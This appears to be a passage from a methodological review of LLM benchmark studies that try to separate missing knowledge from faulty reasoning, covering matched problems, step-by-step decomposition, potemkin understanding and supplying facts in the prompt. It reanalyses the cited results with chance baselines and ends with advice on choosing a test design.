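Thapa and colleagues also began the model's answer with a wrong guess, such as "Hmm, I think the answer is" followed by an incorrect option, and let the model continue. They report that performance usually fell further on reasoning-heavy questions, which is true in relative terms but not always in points. For example, MedReason, a medical model, lost 26.8 points on the knowledge-heavy questions and 24.4 on the reasoning-heavy ones. A large loss may only mean that the model was not very sure of its answer, as with the misleading words that Kassner and Schütze put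 before BERT's questions.

In *Tracing Knowledge and Reasoning in LLMs*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) sorted whole benchmarks instead of single questions, dividing 24 into those that mainly test knowledge and those that mainly test reasoning. They then ran 16 open models on them. Step-by-step prompting raised the average reasoning score of 14 models and the average knowledge score of nine, but only the improvement in reasoning was statistically significant.

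This seems to conflict with the medical results, but the reasoning group here included several mathematics tests, where writing out the calculation clearly helps. Diagnosing a patient depends much more on stored facts. The same prompt can affect scores on two "reasoning" tests quite differently, so a tester should report each test's score as well as the group average.

Wang and colleagues also looked for signs of the difference inside the network. One promising measure was the share of activations close to zero in the lower layers, which varied a lot between tests. Much of this variation came from how the questions ended, and it disappeared when the researchers added "Answer:" to the end of every question. The two groups did not differ significantly with or without this addition.

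Another measure separated knowledge from reasoning better. Before the model wrote anything, a simple classifier could often predict the right option from the model's internal activations on two knowledge tests, and less often on two reasoning tests. But the gap between the two groups was sometimes small. For Qwen2.5-7B, the classifier beat the best fixed answer by 69 points on the science test SciQ and 22 on the biomedical test BioMixQA, both knowledge tests, and by 18 on LogiQA, a reasoning test.

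Wang and colleagues ran a further experiment that needs no access to the models' internals. They replaced the right option with "none of the above", which then became the correct choice. Accuracy on SciQ fell sharply, even with step-by-step prompting, but adding the same phrase as an extra wrong option made little difference. The models had evidently relied on seeing the right answer in the list, though some may also be reluctant to choose "none of the above".

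To find out what a test depends on, Kim, Shim and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmark Profiling*, disabled parts of a model. They wrote 2,000 multiple-choice questions for each of ten abilities, including knowledge recall and deduction. For each ability, they found the parameters that mattered most for its questions and set about 1% of the parameters in certain layers to zero. They then calculated

impact = (original score − new score) / (original score − score from guessing)

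If a model's score on a four-option test falls from 65% to 45%, the impact is 0.5, because the model loses 20 of the 40 points it had scored above chance (25%). In an eight-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model, knowledge recall had one of the largest impacts on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, while quantitative reasoning had only a moderate one. This is surprising, since the problems require few unusual facts. The parameters linked to recall may also do more general work, such as interpreting the question, so the result casts doubt on calling GSM8K a "reasoning" test but doesn't prove that it mainly measures recall.

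### Matching problems that have the same steps

Abdaljalil, Serpedin and Kurban (2026), in *ISOSCI*, tried to hold the reasoning constant and change only the facts. Their test has 144 pairs of science problems. The two problems in a pair come from different sciences but are supposed to have the same solution steps. This is one of the pairs:

- **Physics:** What is the pressure, in atmospheres, of 2.0 mol of an ideal gas that fills 49.2 L at 300 K?
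- **Chemistry:** A weak acid has a concentration of 0.10 M and a dissociation constant of 1.8 × 10⁻⁵. What is its pH?

For each problem, the model has to recall a formula, insert the values and calculate. The physics problem requires PV = nRT, which gives P = 2.0 × 0.0821 × 300 / 49.2 = 1.00. The chemistry problem requires pH = −log √(K × C), which gives 2.87.

The researchers compared a reasoning model, or a model with thinking on, with a standard alternative. If reasoning improves, they argue, the model should do better on both problems in a pair. If it improves on only one, the gain must depend on the facts for that problem. They therefore define

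knowledge-dependent share = pairs with a gain on one problem / pairs with a gain on at least one

Across five comparisons, 69 pairs showed a gain, and 63 of these (91.3%) showed it on only one problem. Abdaljalil and colleagues conclude that reasoning modes mostly help models retrieve facts on problems of this kind.

But a high share is also what we would expect if the gains fell at random. Suppose a model improves on 15 of the 144 original problems and on seven of their 144 partners. If the two sets of gains are unrelated, the expected number of pairs with both is 15 × 7 / 144 = 0.7. The same calculation for every comparison gives:

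| Comparison | Original only | Partner only | Both | Both, expected at random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini and GPT-4o-mini | 5 | 11 | 0 | 0.4 |
| Qwen3-32B, thinking on and off | 12 | 5 | 2 | 0.7 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, thinking on and off | 7 | 1 | 0 | 0.05 |
| DeepSeek-R1 and DeepSeek-V3 | 6 | 2 | 0 | 0.1 |
| QwQ-32B and Qwen2.5-72B | 11 | 3 | 4 | 0.7 |
| Total | 41 | 22 | 6 | 1.9 |

Random scatter would produce about two shared gains and a knowledge-dependent share of about 97%, but there were six shared gains. If anything, improvement on one problem seems to go with improvement on its partner. The evidence for this is also thin, because four of the six came from one comparison. Without that comparison, there were two shared gains, compared with 1.2 expected by chance.

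The measure can also be high when a model improves for reasons other than knowledge. A model can gain on both problems in a pair only if the standard model failed both. GPT-4o-mini answered 61.5% of the problems correctly. If its failures were spread at random, it would have failed both problems in about 21 pairs and exactly one in about 68. A new model that solved every problem would then have a knowledge-dependent share of 68 / 89 = 76%, even if only its reasoning had improved. Abdaljalil and colleagues acknowledge that a real improvement in reasoning can appear on only one problem in a pair, and they call their share an upper bound.

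Turning thinking on made almost no net difference in the two comparisons that tested the same model both ways. With thinking on, Qwen3 got 21 questions right that it had missed with thinking off, and missed 20 that it had got right. Gemini gained eight and lost nine. The standard prompt told every model to "Think step by step", so the models wrote out their reasoning even with thinking off, which makes the similar scores unsurprising.

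A further problem is that about 23% of the model calls in the wider study gave no usable response, mostly because the model reached the limit of 8,192 tokens. On the paired problems, Qwen3 had 88 unusable responses out of 288 with thinking on and 86 with it off. Excluding these raises its accuracy from 37% to 54%. The knowledge-dependent share for the three main comparisons falls only from 95.3% to 94.4%, but random scatter would keep it high with or without the unusable responses.

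The scores for o3-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model, also look doubtful. It got 65.1% of the physics questions right on GPQA Diamond, a graduate-level test, but only 43.6% of the generally easier physics questions from MMLU. Abdaljalil and colleagues take reversals like this as a sign that the choice of test decides whether a reasoning model seems useful. A fault in how the software read o3-mini's answers could have produced the same pattern, so someone should check its responses by hand before drawing conclusions about its knowledge.

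Some of the pairs are faulty too. A model wrote the partner problems, three models checked them, and human experts audited a sample of 50. In one published pair, the first problem is to find a probability about people's oxygen intake, and the second is to find one about salt solutions. The answer key gives 0.6247 for both, but the second answer should be about 0.878. Both problems also depend on the same fact from statistics, although paired problems are not supposed to share any facts. Because of the wrong answer in the key, a model that improved on both problems would get credit for only one, which would count as evidence for knowledge.

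Matched problems are still a good idea. A better version would match each problem with several others, ask every question several times, and count losses as well as gains. It would then compare the number of shared gains with the number expected by chance.

### Following a solution step by step

Another approach divides a long solution into steps to see where the model fails. *Classroom Final Exam* (Gao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) collects 449 university problems, mostly in physics and mathematics, with solutions from the instructors. The best model tested, Gemini 3.1 Pro, solved 59.7%.

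The researchers took problems that Gemini 3 Flash had not solved and split each reference solution into steps, each a short question with an answer. A step might ask for a fact, the result of applying a formula, or a small derivation. The unsolved text-only problems had about 11 steps on average. The researchers gave the model the problem and all the earlier steps with their answers, then asked the next question. The model answered correctly about 80% to 90% of the time.

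They conclude that most failures come from losing track of correct intermediate results in a long solution, not from missing facts or an inability to do single steps. But ordinary mistakes on single steps could also explain the figures, since they would be enough to make most long solutions fail. If a model gets each of 11 steps right 85% of the time, independently of the others, it completes the whole solution 0.85¹¹ = 17% of the time. With 80% accuracy per step, it completes the solution 9% of the time, and with 90%, 31% of the time.

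The step questions also make the work easier because they specify what to calculate next, such as the block's speed after the first collision. Without them, the model would have to work that out itself. A high score on the steps therefore shows that the model can follow the instructor's plan, but doesn't show that it could have made the plan. A missing fact could still cause many of the failures, because one wrong step out of 11 is enough. A tester could check this by labelling each step as recall, planning or calculation and reporting the error rate for each.

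Gao and colleagues then supplied parts of the solution and asked for the final answer. Supplying only the questions for the steps helped much less than supplying both the questions and their answers. One step with its answer could help nearly as much as a long list of questions without answers, and the difference was largest for steps near the middle. The model benefited more from a correct intermediate result than from an outline of the method. This fits the researchers' account, but a result such as a speed or a current depends on both facts and reasoning, so supplying it does not show which of the two the model lacked.

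Their marking method is worth copying. A judge model extracts the final values and compares only those, rather than comparing the model's whole solution with the reference. On 305 solutions that experts had also marked, comparing whole solutions accepted about 20 wrong ones on average, while comparing values accepted about one. The researchers limited thinking to 16,000 tokens, so testers should also check for unfinished reasoning here.

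### Explaining a concept and then using it

A tester can also ask a model to explain a rule and then to apply it. *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from GPT-4o. The model correctly explained that alternate lines rhyme in an ABAB scheme. When asked to fill in a missing word in such a poem, it chose one that did not rhyme, and then correctly said that the word did not rhyme.

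They name this pattern after Potemkin villages, façades built to look like real settlements. Their argument starts from exams for people. A person who thinks a haiku has lines of five, eight and five syllables, instead of five, seven and five, will make the same mistake in every haiku. Because people misunderstand concepts in a limited number of ways, a few well-chosen questions can rule out all the usual misunderstandings. The researchers call such a set a keystone.

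In their notation, an interpretation f of a concept assigns 1 to every valid example or statement and 0 to every invalid one, and f* is the correct interpretation. A set of questions S is a keystone if any human interpretation that agrees with f* on S must be f*. A model could misunderstand the concept in a way no person does and still answer every question in S correctly. S would then not be a valid test of that model, even though it is a valid test for people.

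Mancoridis and colleagues looked for such cases by testing whether models could use concepts they had defined correctly. They asked seven models to define 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology, and 94.2% of the definitions were correct. The models then had to decide whether an example fitted the concept, produce an example of their own, and edit one so that it did or did not fit. The potemkin rate is the share of these tasks that a model gets wrong after defining the concept correctly.

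For the yes-or-no task, the researchers doubled the error rate, so that guessing would give a rate of 1. The published rate of 0.55 therefore means that about 27% of the answers were wrong. In this table, that column shows the ordinary error rate, half the published value:

| Model | Wrong when classifying | Wrong when producing | Wrong when editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 25% | 23% | 29% |
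| GPT-4o | 27% | 38% | 35% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 24% | 39% | 52% |
| Qwen2-VL | 33% | 62% | 52% |
| All seven models | 27% | 40% | 40% |

These models could define concepts more reliably than they could use them. The difference resembles the gap between lenient and strict marks that O'Neill and colleagues found for invented facts, except that here the model has to apply a general rule. DeepSeek-R1, which generates reasoning before answering, did not do much better than the others overall. All seven models date from early 2025 or before, so the rates are weak evidence about current ones.

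The larger claim, that no person would make these mistakes, is weaker because Mancoridis and colleagues did not give the tasks to a comparison group of people. They published examples of failures that they think a person who understood the concept would avoid, and some are convincing. But many people can define iambic pentameter and still write a line that doesn't fit the meter. Some of the psychology questions asked whether a real Reddit post showed a particular bias, which is a matter of judgment even for experts. Without human scores, a tester cannot tell how much of a 40% error rate is specific to language models.

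Another objection is that one definition is too little evidence of understanding, for a person or a model. To test this, the researchers credited a model with passing the keystone only if it also answered some yes-or-no questions correctly. Models that passed this longer test did only modestly better on ten further questions. Rhyme and metre may also be unusually hard for language models, because they process tokens and have no direct access to how words sound.

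The researchers also devised a version that needs no human marking. A model that has answered an MMLU question correctly writes five related questions, answers them, and grades its own answers in a separate conversation. The researchers also have it write and grade slightly wrong answers. Each grade that differs from the expected one counts as a potemkin. The average rate was 0.62 on the doubled scale, or 31% of the grades.

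They call this a lower bound on misunderstanding, since either the answer or the grade must be wrong. In one of their examples, Claude 3.5 Sonnet correctly wrote that two people are third cousins if one's father's grandfather and the other's mother's grandfather were brothers, but then marked this answer wrong. People who know what a third cousin is also make such mistakes when tracing family trees. Also, when the model is asked for a deliberately wrong answer, it may accidentally write a right one and then grade it correctly, which would still count against it.

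A simpler check gave quite different results. Models produced an example or a non-example of a concept and later had to say which it was. OpenAI's o3-mini was almost perfectly consistent, with an inconsistency score of 0.03, where 1 is no better than chance, but its potemkin rate on the automatic test was 0.66. GPT-4o was the least consistent model, at 0.64, but its potemkin rate was lower, at 0.46. The two procedures evidently do not measure one general lack of understanding. A tester who wants to know whether a model can use a concept should report the error rate for each task, next to the scores of people who can define the concept.

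### Putting the facts in the prompt

If missing facts cause a model's errors, supplying them should remove the errors. A tester can ask each question twice, once as it stands and once with the necessary facts before it. For the gas problem, the second prompt would include PV = nRT and the value of R, 0.0821. Each question then has four possible outcomes:

| Without the facts | With the facts | Likely explanations |
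|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | The model can recall and apply the facts, or it has memorised the answer |
| Wrong | Right | It lacked the facts, could not recall them, or did not realise it needed them |
| Wrong | Wrong | It cannot apply the facts, or it needs another fact that the tester left out |
| Right | Wrong | The added text distracted it, or the first answer was a lucky guess |

Suppose a model scores 60% without being given the relevant facts and 85% with them. Supplying the facts recovers 25 of the 40 lost points, and the other 15 are mainly due to faulty reasoning, misreading or flawed questions. On a multiple-choice test, the 15 points understate these failures, because the model will guess some answers correctly.

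The retrieval experiment by Thapa and colleagues comes close to this design. They preceded each medical question with the two most similar questions from a training set and their solutions. Llama 3.1 8B rose from 48.4% to 57.3% on knowledge-heavy questions and from 36.0% to 43.5% on reasoning-heavy ones. Some of this gain must come from facts in the solutions, but the solutions also show the model how to reason. Step-by-step prompting alone did almost as well on knowledge-heavy questions (56.9%) and somewhat less well on reasoning-heavy ones (40.7%). A cleaner test would supply the medical facts without the worked reasoning.

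Supplying only the necessary facts can remove some of the reasoning from a question. A model that sees only PV = nRT, for example, no longer has to decide which law applies. A tester can restore that choice by mixing the necessary facts with others from the same subject, as exam formula sheets often do. The difference between the scores with the full set and with only the necessary facts then shows how much trouble the model has choosing among them. An unrelated passage of the same length is a useful control, since filler text alone can improve a model's answers.

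The opposite problem is that a model may ignore the supplied text and answer from memory. *CareMedEval dataset* (2025) describes a test in which models receive biomedical articles and answer questions about them. The paper cautions that the articles are on the internet, so some right answers may come from memorisation. It proposes changing the articles to see whether models can reason over the new content.

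The gas problem is easy to change in this way. If the prompt says that R is 0.1 in an imaginary world, the pressure becomes 2.0 × 0.1 × 300 / 49.2 = 1.22. A model that still answers 1.00 has used the value of R it learned in training. It may still be able to use the supplied value but have treated the change as an error, so the prompt should state clearly that the new value applies.

Supplying facts does not always solve the problem. Wang and colleagues cite one 2026 study in which models had the facts they needed to compare two things but relied on superficial cues, and another from the same year in which models failed at multi-step reasoning even when the relevant knowledge was available. If a person has confirmed that the facts in the prompt are sufficient, a low score is the best simple evidence that more knowledge would not help.

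### Choosing a design

The choice depends on what the tester plans to do with the result:

| Question | Design | Essential check |
|---|---|---|
| Would a search tool or reference text help? | The same questions with and without the facts | Add unrelated text of the same length |
| Which kinds of exam question does the model get wrong? | Sort the questions by what they require | Have two people label a sample, and compare questions of similar length |
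| Does thinking improve reasoning or recall? | Matched problems, with thinking on and off | Calculate the shared gains expected at random |
| Where does a long solution go wrong? | Questions about each step | Compare the final score with the one implied by the step scores |
| Can the model use a rule that it can explain? | A definition followed by several uses | Give the same tasks to people |

For most testers who already have an exam, supplying the facts is the best place to start. It uses the existing questions and answer key, and the result helps them decide whether to add a search tool. Sorting the questions takes less effort for a very large exam, but it only describes the questions, and a model can fail a "reasoning" question because it lacks a fact. Testers can also combine the two methods by supplying the facts for a sample of each kind of question and checking whether the labels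 predict which errors disappear.

Step questions are worth the extra work when the problems are long and good solutions already exist. Matched problems take the most care to write, and a small set gives little information about improvement. In the five comparisons by Abdaljalil and colleagues, between eight and 19 pairs showed any gain, too few to estimate how often gains are shared. A tester could first run a pilot with about 50 pairs to estimate how often the two models' results differ, and use that to work out how many pairs the full test needs.
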